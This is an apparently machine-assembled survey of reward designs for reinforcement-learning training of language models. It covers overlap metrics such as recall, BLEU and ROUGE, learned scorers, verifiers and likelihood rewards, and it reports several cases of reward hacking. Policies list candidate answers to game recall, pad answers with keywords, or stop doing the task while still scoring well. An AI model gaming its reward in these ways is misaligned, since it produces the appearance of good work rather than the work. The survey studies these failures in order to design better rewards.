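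$$R(y, y^*) - 0.2 \cdot \min\!\left(\max\!\left(\log_2 \frac{|y|}{8\,|y^*|},\, 0\right),\, 4\right)$$

where $R$ is recall and the bars denote length. The answers got shorter, but the policy began listing candidate answers, which raises the chance that one of them is right. The formula leaves plenty of room for this, because the penalty starts only when the answer is more than eight times as long as the reference. With a two-word reference, the policy can name eight two-word candidates for free. Doubling the length beyond that costs 0.2, which is still a good bargain if the longer list contains the right answer and the shorter one doesn't.

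The third reward came from a verifier, a larger Qwen model that gave 1 if the answer agreed with the reference and 0 if it didn't. The policy trained on this reward scored 34.71 points higher than the one trained on plain recall and 19.48 points higher than the one trained on penalized recall. The same Qwen model did the final scoring, so the comparison favors the policy trained on its decisions. But the growth in response length is independent evidence that recall failed. Wu, Guan and colleagues still report token recall as the test score in their main results, where answers that list several candidates would also score well.

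### Agreement with human judgment

Researchers doubted overlap scores long before anyone used them with GRPO. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, studied a system that retrieved documents and then wrote a long answer. When they gave it random documents instead of the retrieved ones, its ROUGE-L score hardly changed. This was mainly evidence that the system was ignoring its documents. But they considered ROUGE-L too limited to establish that on its own, so they also had people compare the two sets of answers, which supported the finding.

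In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) tested metrics by how often the higher-scoring answer was also the one a person preferred. They assembled 3,478 human comparisons of overall quality, with smaller sets for coherence and factuality. The annotators often disagreed with each other, which limits how well any metric can do on such a test.

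The results also depend on the type of question. According to *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025), ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed well with human ratings on WikiEval, a set of questions about Wikipedia pages. They agreed poorly on Antique, whose questions, like the one about first impressions, mostly ask for explanations or advice, and on ASQA, whose questions are ambiguous. Language model graders agreed with people on all three datasets, but exact match did better than GPT-4o on ASQA, probably because each reading of a question there has a short answer that a program can look for.

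### BLEU as a reward

The best evidence in favor of overlap comes from Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*. They used BLEU, a metric for machine translation that counts matching sequences of one to four words. If $p_n$ is the precision for sequences of $n$ words and each length has equal weight, then

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/a} & \text{if } a \le r \end{cases}$$

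BP is a brevity penalty, which BLEU needs because the rest of the formula measures only precision. For the one-word answer "Smile" and the ten-word reference, the penalty is $e^{-9}$, or about 0.0001. D shares no two-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU would be zero without smoothing.

Chang and colleagues first checked BLEU against votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. On about 900 pairs, always choosing the longer answer agreed with the voters 65.1% of the time. BLEU with five references agreed 74.2% of the time, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters agreed 76.7% of the time. BLEU's agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. It was above 72% with a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, but 60.9% with one from a very small Qwen model, which was worse than choosing by length. References from Gemini 2.5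 Pro, a strong model, were 4.5 times as long as the answers and gave only 69.5% agreement.

They then trained three models with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, using either BLEU or the reward model as the reward. The two rewards worked about equally well. Even on creative tasks, where one would expect a single reference to do the most harm, the larger Qwen model scored 66.7 with BLEU and 67.2 with the reward model. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which answer was which. One found the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%.

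BLEU can be a useful reward even though it gives D a score of nearly zero, because it doesn't have to rank every good answer correctly. Many of the policy's samples ignore an instruction, get a fact wrong or use the wrong format. Chang and colleagues show examples in which BLEU scores an answer higher because it has the right number or the requested headings. If these flawed samples are more common than unusual good answers, average quality can rise even though BLEU scores answers like D too low.

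Two other studies got worse results from overlap. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used BLEU as a baseline. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The table compares the three studies. "Imitation" means supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the references word for word. The studies use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a row.

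| Study | Starting model | Before training | Imitation | Overlap reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, base | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 (BLEU) | 45.9 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, base | 11.6 | 36.3 | 31.6 (BLEU) | 37.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 3.59 | 2.59 | 3.37 (ROUGE-L), 3.49 (BERTScore) | 3.99 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 3.21 | 2.57 | 2.62 (ROUGE-L), 2.47 (BERTScore) | 3.79 |

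Much of the difference probably comes from how good the references were compared with the policy's own answers. An overlap reward pulls the policy toward the references, which helps only if they are better than what the policy already writes. The first two studies started from base models, which had little or no training in following instructions, and imitating the references improved them. Li and colleagues started from models that already answered questions well. Some of their references were casual Reddit posts, which they acknowledge may be wrong or of low quality. Imitating these made the models much worse. By GPT-4's ratings, the overlap rewards slightly harmed the 3B model and harmed the 1.5B model about as much as imitation did.

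Prompt selection may explain the gap between the first two rows. Chang and colleagues trained on the prompts where the base model's BLEU was lowest, whereas Jiang and colleagues chose theirs at random. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, Chang and colleagues got an average of 45.3 from training on the hardest prompts, 40.7 from random ones and 33.4 from the easiest, which was slightly below the untrained model. BLEU may work best where the policy's answers are furthest from the reference, because those answers are more likely to be real failures than good answers in different words.

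The comparison with imitation also became less favorable to BLEU when they trained the imitating models for as many steps as GRPO. The imitating 7B model then scored 45.8, slightly ahead of the one trained with BLEU, and the imitating 3B model scored 37.7 against 33.8 with BLEU. BLEU is a workable reward, but these results don't show that reinforcement learning adds much to imitating good references.

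### A small scorer trained on ratings

Li and colleagues proposed PrefBERT, a model with only 150 million parameters, as an alternative to overlap. It takes the reference and the answer and outputs a number between 0 and 1. They trained it on 19,000 examples, each with an answer given a quality rating $s$ from 1 to 5 relative to a reference. Training minimized the squared error between the model's output and $(s-1)/4$.

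As a GRPO reward, PrefBERT did far better than ROUGE-L or BERTScore with the same references. GPT-4 gave the 3B policy trained with PrefBERT an average of 3.98 out of 5 and the 1.5B policy 3.74, close to the results with a reward model about 20 times PrefBERT's size. The two overlap rewards hardly rose during training. Policies trained on them gave generic answers, such as defining three AI technologies when the prompt asked for them to be categorized. Those answers resemble the generic answer E, which overlap rewards cannot penalize if its vocabulary fits the reference.

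Four of the researchers then rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. They disagreed sharply with GPT-4 about the reward model's policy, whose answers averaged 710 words, and scored it 2.55, below the untrained model's 3.21. The reported score for PrefBERT's policy, whose answers averaged 258 words, is 3.36. That figure must be wrong, because the policy's averages on the three datasets were 3.5, 3.55 and 3.6. Its lead over the ROUGE-L (3.31) and BERTScore (3.23) policies is therefore probably larger than the very small one reported. The raters also scored the ROUGE-L and BERTScore policies slightly above the untrained 3B model, so the slight harm that GPT-4 found at that size is uncertain.

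PrefBERT never receives the question, so it can measure relevance only through the reference. It may also have learned to detect general signs of quality. The share of answers with structured formatting rose from 29% in the untrained model to 81% in the policy trained with PrefBERT. Raters often remarked on the readability of such answers, which is a real improvement but not one in relevance.

### Selecting the words that matter

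Most of the words in a reference could be different without changing the advice. Jiang and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o-mini select the important ones before training. It first lists the key points that an answer must address, then picks keywords for each point from the reference. These make up about 15% of the text. During training, a program finds the keywords in the policy's answer and compares their order with the order in the reference:

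$$r_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{\text{LCS}\!\left(K^*_k, K_k\right)}{\max\!\left(|K^*_k|, |K_k|\right)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of key points, $K^*_k$ and $K_k$ are the keyword sequences for point $k$ in the reference and the answer, and LCS is the length of their longest common subsequence. The other half of the reward comes from short Python programs, also written by GPT-4o-mini, that check properties such as length and formatting against the reference.

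Suppose the three key points in the short reference have the keywords "on time", "smile" and "eye". The short version of A misses the first and matches the other two, so its content reward is 2/3. D gets 0. B matches all three, but its sentence about eye colour repeats "eye", which reduces that point to 1/2 and the total to 5/6. B's remarks about the clock and the handshakes contain no keywords, so they don't affect its content reward. Only the length check in the style reward can penalize them.

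The 7B base model averaged 39.8 on the five benchmarks when trained with the full reward, compared with 37.3 with the reward model in the table above. The full reward also improved instruction-tuned models, raising the 3B one from 29.3 to 36.4. GPT-4o-mini wrote the references and is probably much better than a 3B model, so this gain fits the idea that references should be better than the policy's own answers.

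Jiang and colleagues also changed one component at a time on the 3B base model, where the full reward scored 31.1:

| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 31.1 |
| One reference instead of three | 30.7 |
| No style reward | 28.3 |
| Random words from the reference as keywords | 27.0 |
| No content reward | 18.1 |
| Share of keywords present, ignoring order and repetition | 17.8 |

The last row shows the same failure as recall. When the reward was the percentage of keywords present, the policy wrote very long answers to include as many as possible, and it did worse than with no content reward. The style reward was still in place, but its length checks didn't prevent this. Carefully chosen keywords do about four points better than random ones, but random keywords still give most of the benefit, so much of the signal seems to be general resemblance to a good answer.

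### Adding overlap to other scores

Another approach is to make overlap one part of a larger reward. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAPO*, train a model with 8 billion parameters to answer medical questions in Chinese, using the sum

$$r = \alpha_1 r_{\text{format}} + \alpha_2 r_{\text{ROUGE-L}} + \alpha_3 r_{\text{reranker}} + \alpha_4 r_{\text{judge}}$$

No part of this reward compares the final answer with the patient's question. Its ROUGE-L component compares characters instead of words. Its reranker, which would usually score a document for a query, takes the reference as the query and the answer as the document. The LLM judge receives the question but grades only the reasoning that the model writes before its answer.

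The parts of a combined reward can also disagree. In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained one policy only on answers with above-average rewards and trained another only to make below-average answers less likely. On general medical questions, the judge scored the first policy higher (0.783 versus 0.544), while ROUGE-L and the reranker scored the second higher (0.194 versus 0.147 and 0.792 versus 0.688). A weighted sum hides this disagreement, and the weights determine which policy gets the higher total.

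Learning only from above-average answers also made the policy's output less varied, a particular danger when one reference determines which answers count as above average. *EAPO* counters this by giving above-average answers less weight when the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, falls below its starting value. On the urology test set, ROUGE-L rose from 0.312 with ordinary GRPO to 0.330 with this method, but the best fixed weighting reached 0.337. Zeng and colleagues didn't remove any of the four components to test its effect, so ROUGE-L's contribution is unknown.

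### Using several references

Using more references seems an obvious way to score D more fairly. BLEU can use several, counting a word sequence as a match if it occurs in any of them. Jiang and colleagues use three references and take the best match for each key point. If one of the three recommended listening, D could earn some credit.

However, the measured benefit of using several references is small. In the Chatbot Arena test, scores based on five references agreed with people about two percentage points more often than scores based on a single good one. In training, Chang and colleagues got an average of 44.2 with five references and 45.3 with only the original reference. About half of the original references were written by people. Jiang and colleagues gained 0.4 points by going from one reference to three.

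One possible reason is that language models wrote most of the extra references. If five models all recommend punctuality and a smile, their answers word the same advice differently, which helps A much more than D. References chosen to differ in content might do better, but even a dozen would cover only a fraction of the good ways to answer the question.

Standard benchmarks may also fail to detect the penalty on unusual answers, because they score the quality of each answer and not the range of advice a policy can give. Jiang and colleagues checked for variety by sampling five answers to each prompt and measuring how much they overlapped. Their policy's answers were about as varied as those of a policy trained with a reward model. But this test compares wording, so a policy that always gives the same advice, such as to be punctual and smile, could pass by phrasing it differently each time.

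## Does it help when a language model uses the reference answer to score?

A language model can detect that "be punctual" and "arrive on time" mean the same thing, which a count of shared words would miss. Researchers have used this ability in two kinds of reward. A verifier receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and checks whether the two answers agree. A likelihood reward measures how probable the reference answer is after the policy has written its reasoning. Both work well on closed-ended questions, but there is less evidence for open-ended ones, and neither reward measures relevance directly.

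### Yes, no, or the probability of yes

If $V$ is the verifier, $x$ the question, $y$ the policy's answer and $y^*$ the reference, the reward can take two forms:

$$R_{\text{binary}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } V \text{ outputs "yes"} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad R_{\text{soft}} = P_V(\text{yes} \mid x, y^*, y)$$

The soft version takes almost no extra computation, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token anyway. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) had already scored solutions to math problems by the probability of "Yes", though without a reference. The soft version matters most when the verifier rejects every answer in a group. Four rejections produce four binary rewards of 0, which give GRPO no training signal. Soft rewards of 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.02 still rank the answers, though the ranking may be mostly noise.

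In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested both forms on two collections of Chinese questions that they translated into English. One has 773,000 school math problems, whose reference answers average 34 to 54 words depending on the school level. The other has 638,000 college exam questions from at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law, economics and psychology.

They trained their own verifier in three steps:

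1. They set aside 40,000 questions and trained a policy on them, sampling four answers per question.
2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large general model, decided whether each answer matched its reference. This produced 160,000 judgments.
3. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to reproduce those judgments.

The answers came from a policy in the middle of training, so they included the formatting faults that occur in practice. In all these experiments, the verifier received only the last non-empty line of each answer, where the conclusion usually is.

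Su and colleagues also checked the large model's judgments by comparing them with GPT-4o's. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was above 0.86 for math and above 0.88 for the college questions. This is strong agreement, though two models can share the same mistakes. Deciding whether a final line matches an expert's answer seems much better defined than rating relevance from 1 to 10.

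The table gives the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter policy after training with different rewards. RLOO, REINFORCE and REINFORCE++ are related reinforcement learning algorithms. The binary rule checks whether the reference text appears in the answer, and the soft rule measures word overlap.

| Reward | Math, RLOO | College, RLOO | College, REINFORCE | College, REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
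| Rule, binary | 58.5 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 25.0 |
| Rule, soft | 44.6 | 16.6 | 20.3 | 21.4 |
| 72B verifier, binary | 61.6 | 28.4 | 26.6 | 30.3 |
| 72B verifier, soft | 62.4 | 30.6 | 30.3 | 28.8 |
| 7B verifier, binary | 63.0 | 28.1 | 27.3 | 29.1 |
| 7B verifier, soft | 62.9 | 30.0 | 31.2 | 29.0 |

Before training, the policy scored 43.4 on math and 15.0 on the college questions. Every verifier beat every rule, and the small verifier did about as well as its teacher model. Soft rewards made little difference in math, probably because the verifier's decisions there were nearly certain. On the college questions, they helped with two of the algorithms but not with REINFORCE++.

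The gap widened as Su and colleagues increased the training set from 20,000 to 100,000 questions. Accuracy on the college questions rose from 30.8 to 35.0 with the small verifier and fell from 26.2 to 16.9 with the rule. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also graded the tests, which favors policies trained on its own judgments or on a copy of them. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Qwen's judgments agree closely with GPT-4o's.

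### A verifier that reasons first

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, trained a verifier with only 1.5 billion parameters. It writes out its reasoning $c$ before a verdict $v$ of true or false:

$$(c, v) \sim P_V(\,\cdot \mid x, y^*, s)$$

Here $s$ is the short final answer that a program extracts from the policy's response. In one of the paper's examples, the question asks for the work done in pushing a box, the reference answer is "4.9 J" and the policy's answer is "4.9 N·m". A rule rejects the policy's answer, but the verifier accepts it because the units are equivalent.

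On a sample of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash considered correct, this verifier agreed 78.7% of the time and a rule only 22.2%, so the verifier wrongly rejects far fewer answers than the rule does. Because the sample contained no answers that Gemini had rejected, a verifier that accepted everything would have scored 100%, and the figures don't measure how often this verifier wrongly accepts an answer.

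The benefit in training was smaller. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 60.1 after 120 steps when trained with the verifier and 58.1 when trained with the rule. On math and on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the difference was 0.4 points. A policy can still improve a good deal when trained with a rule that misses many correct answers, as long as the answers the rule accepts are correct.

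### How probable the reference becomes

A verifier takes up memory during training, and the policy may learn to exploit its mistakes. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, therefore did without one. Their policy writes some reasoning $z$, a program puts the reference where the policy's answer would go, and the policy itself supplies the probability of that reference:

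$$R(x,z) = \pi(y^* \mid x, z) = \prod_{t} \pi\big(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t}\big)$$

where $y^*_t$ is token $t$ of the reference and $y^*_{<t}$ is everything before it. If exactly one string is correct, this equals the average reward from exact match. Suppose that after some reasoning the policy would write "eleven" 30% of the time. Sampling an answer and checking it gives 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, whereas the formula gives 0.3 every time. The average is the same, with less random variation.

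The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as references get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 5-token reference has a probability of about 0.33 and a 50-token reference about 0.00001. Zhou and colleagues trained only on references shorter than seven tokens.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, replaced the product with an average:

$$R(x,z) = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t} \pi\big(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t}\big) - b\right)$$

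The baseline $b$ is the same average computed without any reasoning. It is identical for every answer to a question, so under GRPO it affects training only through clipping, which sets the reward to 0 when the reasoning makes the reference less probable. Averaging the token probabilities instead of multiplying them makes the reward less sensitive to a single unlikely token. If the probabilities change from (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) to (0.05, 0.7, 0.9), the product becomes five times as large, while the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. When Yu and colleagues used a likelihood based on the product, their model's score on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, fell from 55.4 to 33.5.

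Neither formula includes the policy's answer $y$, the text that a user would see, so both score only the reasoning. Yu and colleagues still apply the reward to the whole response, so a digression in the answer becomes more likely if the reasoning before it scored above average. Zhou and colleagues instead train the policy to write the reference after its own reasoning, and they give this training more weight when the reasoning made the reference probable.

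Ignoring the policy's final answer does little harm when its reasoning already determines that answer. For example, a policy that has concluded there are eleven films will almost certainly answer "eleven". Yu and colleagues tested this by having people mark sampled responses to 100 questions as correct or incorrect. On the 50 general questions, a rule ranked a correct response above an incorrect one 61% of the time, and the verifier from Ma and colleagues did so 69% of the time, counting ties as half. The likelihood reward did better than both.

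The reward from Yu and colleagues also did well in training. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with it averaged 53.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6 using a rule and 49.4 using the method of Zhou and colleagues. The model released by Ma and colleagues averaged 52.0. Zhou and colleagues compared their own reward with the verifier from Ma and colleagues on newer Qwen models. With 8 billion parameters, the model scored 67.2 on MMLU-Pro using their reward and 65.9 using the verifier. With 1.7 billion, the scores were nearly the same, at 46.9 and 47.0.

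### The missing open-ended questions

These experiments contained hardly any open-ended questions. Ma and colleagues used a language model to select 230,000 training questions with short, verifiable answers, and Yu and Zhou both trained models on subsets of that collection. MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SuperGPQA are multiple-choice tests. The other benchmarks mostly have short answers, such as a number or an expression.

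The college questions from Su and colleagues look more open, but the researchers made them by removing the wrong options from multiple-choice questions. This can make a question more open than its author intended. Suppose an exam asked which of four gases contributes to global warming, and methane was the only correct option. Without the options, "carbon dioxide" is just as good an answer, but a verifier with "methane" as its reference should reject it.

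Zhou and colleagues examined what happens when a correct answer can be written in several ways, such as 8/5 and 1.6. They added equivalent answers to a set of math problems and got slightly better results. The experiment is relevant to A, which rewords the reference, but not to D, which gives different advice.

In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) criticize all three studies for testing only objective questions. They add that open-ended tasks usually have poor references or none, and their own method uses no reference. Other researchers have kept the reference and tried to make it work for longer answers.

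### Likelihood rewards for long answers

Taking the logarithm of the likelihood keeps it usable for long references. Over 50 tokens, probabilities of 0.80 and 0.85 per token give likelihoods that are both close to zero, but their logarithms are −11.2 and −8.1. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared the likelihood with its logarithm on mathematical proofs and on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with mostly long answers. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the references higher probability.

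On Alpaca, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 4.04. Training on the plain probability brought this down to 3.66, and training on the log-probability brought it to 2.44. Imitating the references also gave 2.44. The two methods tied because the policy trained on the log-probability almost stopped reasoning, which turned the method into imitation. Its reasoning shrank from 84 tokens to 17, including formatting, and on the proofs a Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9.

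Kwiatkowski and colleagues could keep the reasoning long with a length penalty or a stronger KL penalty, but the results got worse. They have no complete explanation. They also didn't have anyone rate the long answers, so their results measure how well the policies predict the reference answers, not how well the policies answer questions.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, did compare the answers themselves. They noticed that most words in a long reference are about equally predictable whatever the policy has reasoned, and that typically only 2–3% of the tokens depend on the reasoning. An average over all tokens drowns these out. Their reward for reasoning $z_i$ gives them more weight:

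$$R(x,z_i) = \sum_{t} w_t \,\text{clip}\Big(\pi\big(y^*_t \mid x, z_i, y^*_{<t}\big)\Big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\omega\sigma_t}}{\sum_k e^{\omega\sigma_k}}$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of token $t$'s probability across the group, $\omega$ controls how much extra weight goes to tokens whose probability varies more, and the clipping limits very high and very low probabilities. In the reference answer about first impressions, "smile" might get a high weight and "the" a low one.

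They tested the reward on revising paragraphs of scientific papers and on open-ended medical questions. The figures are win rates against the untrained model, so 50 means no improvement.

| Reward | Paper revision | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 40.8 | 46.7 |
| Average log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 |
| Average probability | 54.3 | 52.3 |
| Weighted probability | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Weighted probability, with checks on the answers | 61.6 | 56.1 |

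Xu and colleagues added the checks because the policy sometimes stopped revising the paragraphs but still received high rewards, which can happen because the formula leaves out the answer. The checks are yes/no criteria, and training skips a group of answers if too few answers in it pass. Selecting questions on which the reasoning made a clear difference raised the win rates further, to 63.7 and 57.6.

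Xu and colleagues also tried placing the policy's full response, including the answer, before the reference, which lets the answer affect the reward. Without the checks, the win rates hardly changed (57.5 and 54.3). The reward still measures how well the preceding text predicts one reference. They do not recommend the method for creative writing, where no such reference exists.

Two later methods also use the log-likelihood of the reference answer. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses it for questions with a definite final answer, as a finer signal than a verifier's yes or no. *OPERA* (2026) uses it for open-ended reasoning. It rewards a step in which the policy reconsiders its work only if the step raises the log-likelihood. The reward doesn't depend on how large the increase is, so the policy gains nothing from inflating the increase.

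### Comparing two answers with the reference at hand

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the verifier most directly to open-ended instructions. The judge receives an instruction, a reference and two answers, and chooses the better answer without having to decide whether either is correct. The prompt includes instructions to mark down unrelated information, check facts against the reference, consider how closely each answer matches it, and discourage content that goes beyond it.

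Across 11 judge models and five sets of human preferences, the judges agreed with people 79.1% of the time with a reference from GPT-4o and 73.7% without one. Prompting them only to pick the answer more similar to the reference gave 77.7%. Weaker judges gained the most. Llama-3-8B improved from 72.3% to 77.5%, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model improved only from 85.6% to 85.9%.

Shi and colleagues then used the judge in training. They first trained each policy to imitate reference answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. The policy then wrote five answers to each of 60,000 instructions and judged all ten pairs itself. They trained it on the best and worst answers to each instruction using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a numerical reward. The table shows scores on two benchmarks where a language model compares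 the policy's answers with GPT-4's.

| Source of the preferences | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Judge without reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Judge with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
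| Trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

The reference helps here, and a judge uses it much better than an overlap formula does. The improvement was large for coding and math. On creative tasks, it was still considerable for Llama but smaller for Qwen. Shi and colleagues suggest that Qwen had too little earlier training to use references well on open-ended tasks. A single reference may also be less informative when many answers would be good.

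### Agreement is not relevance

D shows the limits of all these methods. Even a perfect verifier will reject it, because advice to listen and use people's names does not match a reference about punctuality and smiling. D then gets the same 0 as C, the CV advice, although the verifier had the question and could have told them apart. The verifier uses the question to interpret an answer, as with the units of work, but still judges the answer against the reference. A likelihood reward has a similar effect, since reasoning about how people like to be heard is unlikely to make "arrive on time" more probable.

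B has the opposite problem, because a verifier may give it the same 1 as A. It contains all the advice in the short reference and contradicts none of it. Su and colleagues' prompt requires an exact match, which might exclude B, but a verifier that took this literally could exclude A as well. And because their verifier receives only the last line of a response, a policy could digress on every earlier line without losing reward. Verifiers also make more obvious mistakes, sometimes rewarding responses with no real content.

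Ma and colleagues limit padding by subtracting 0.05 for each unit of difference in length between the answer and the reference, up to 0.5. If length is counted in words, the short version of A would keep 0.95 and B only 0.5. This works for B, but it would penalize an equally long answer just as much, even if every sentence were relevant.

The judge from Shi and colleagues is better able to catch B's digressions, since its instructions mention unrelated information. It could also prefer D to C, because it has the question when it compares them. But it should prefer A to D, because everything in D goes beyond the reference.

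Xu and colleagues suggest averaging their reward over several references but haven't tried it. For open-ended questions, it would make more sense to take the highest score, because an average would penalize D even if it matched one of the references.

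## Can people's marks on irrelevant passages be turned into a reward?

Most of the rewards described so far give an entire answer one number, so B's advice about punctuality and its remark about the quartz clock get the same credit. A human reader can mark the digression itself. In 2023, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on such marks. Theirs is an early and detailed design that gives relevance its own reward, separate from factuality and completeness.

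### What the annotators marked

The questions came from ASQA, the set of ambiguous factual questions mentioned earlier, and each came with Wikipedia passages to answer from. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a small language model, on 1,000 human-written answers. It then answered another 2,853 training questions and 500 development questions, and 15 workers who had passed a qualification task marked the faults in one answer to each:

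- text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent
- text that the passages contradicted or didn't support
- information in the passages that the answer should have included

Of the passages workers marked, 76% were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. That share is somewhat inflated, because workers checked facts only in text they hadn't already marked for one of those problems. They judged 75% of the answers incomplete.

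The instructions defined text as irrelevant if it neither answered the question nor gave crucial background. Background counted as crucial if the reference answer used it. A direct answer could therefore be relevant without appearing in the reference, as long as the passages contained it. This is fairer to unusual answers than word overlap, but whether a background detail counted as relevant still depended on what one writer chose to include in the reference.

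Two workers marked the same 300 answers but seldom agreed on exactly where a fault began and ended, so Wu and colleagues split each sentence at its commas and semicolons and compared the marks on each sub-sentence. In 83% of cases, the workers agreed on whether a sub-sentence contained a fault of the first kind.

### From marks to a reward

The relevance model is a Longformer, which classifies text rather than generating it. Its input is the question and the answer, without the passages, and a separator precedes each sub-sentence of the answer. At each separator, the model predicts whether the next sub-sentence is faulty. The last token of that sub-sentence receives a reward of −1 if the model predicts a fault and +1 otherwise. The training data contained 7,379 faulty sub-sentences and 8,059 sound ones, after Wu and colleagues discarded marks shorter than five words, which they considered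 mostly trivial or too strict.

A second model classifies whole sentences as factual or not, using the passages. A third scores the completeness of the full answer. If $R_k$ is model $k$, $w_k$ its weight, and $T_j^k$ the position of the last token in its segment $j$, the reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

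The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at the end of a segment and 0 elsewhere, and the last term is the KL penalty. The standard weights are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

Suppose a version of B has three sentences of one sub-sentence each, the passages support all three, and the completeness model gives the answer a score of −0.2.

| Part of B | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Reward |
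|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Be on time and smile." | +0.3 | +0.5 | – | +0.80 |
| "Handshakes already appear on Greek carvings." | −0.3 | +0.5 | – | +0.20 |
| "The quartz clock dates from 1927." | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.06 | +0.14 |

Scoring the parts separately gives the advice a much higher reward than either digression, as intended, but both digressions still receive a positive reward. B's total is 1.14 before the KL penalty, whereas the advice alone would receive 0.74 if its completeness score were the same. A factually correct digression receives a positive reward because factuality has a larger weight than relevance. PPO could still discourage it, since it compares rewards with its second network's predictions, and a relevant sentence in the same place would have received a higher reward.

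The total reward also depends on punctuation. If a comma joined the two digressions into one sentence, they would incur two relevance penalties but earn only one factuality reward, for a total of −0.1 instead of +0.4. The factuality model's scores for digressions are also uncertain, because its training skipped sentences whose only fault was of the first kind.

### What the relevance reward achieved

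Wu and colleagues compared their policy with the starting model, a model fine-tuned on human-written answers to all the training questions, and a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, which learned from the same workers' preferences between whole answers. Workers then examined the policies' answers to 200 test questions.

The policy trained with three rewards had fewer irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent sub-sentences than the starting model or the preference-trained policy. The improvement over the starting model was small at best, and the relevance model detected none, accepting 51.3% of sub-sentences from both. It accepted only 48.2% from the preference-trained policy, which workers also found had more of these errors than the starting model. So the relevance reward mostly prevented a decline, while the other two rewards improved factual accuracy and coverage.

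Workers preferred the new policy's overall quality for 30.5% of the 200 questions and the preference-trained policy's for 24.5%. That is a difference of 12 questions, which could be chance. The result for completeness was clearer, with the new policy winning on 19.5% of questions and losing on 9.5%.

Removing one reward at a time shows what each contributes. The relevance and factuality columns give the share of segments that the corresponding reward model accepted on the development questions.

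| Rewards used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 43.1 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 44.3 | 102 |
| No relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 38.5 | 179 |
| No factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 43.2 | 78 |
| No completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 43.6 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied large parts of the passages into its answers. ROUGE also fell, which matters because it doesn't depend on the reward models. Removing the factuality reward gave the highest relevance, but the short, direct answers it produced contained many invented facts.

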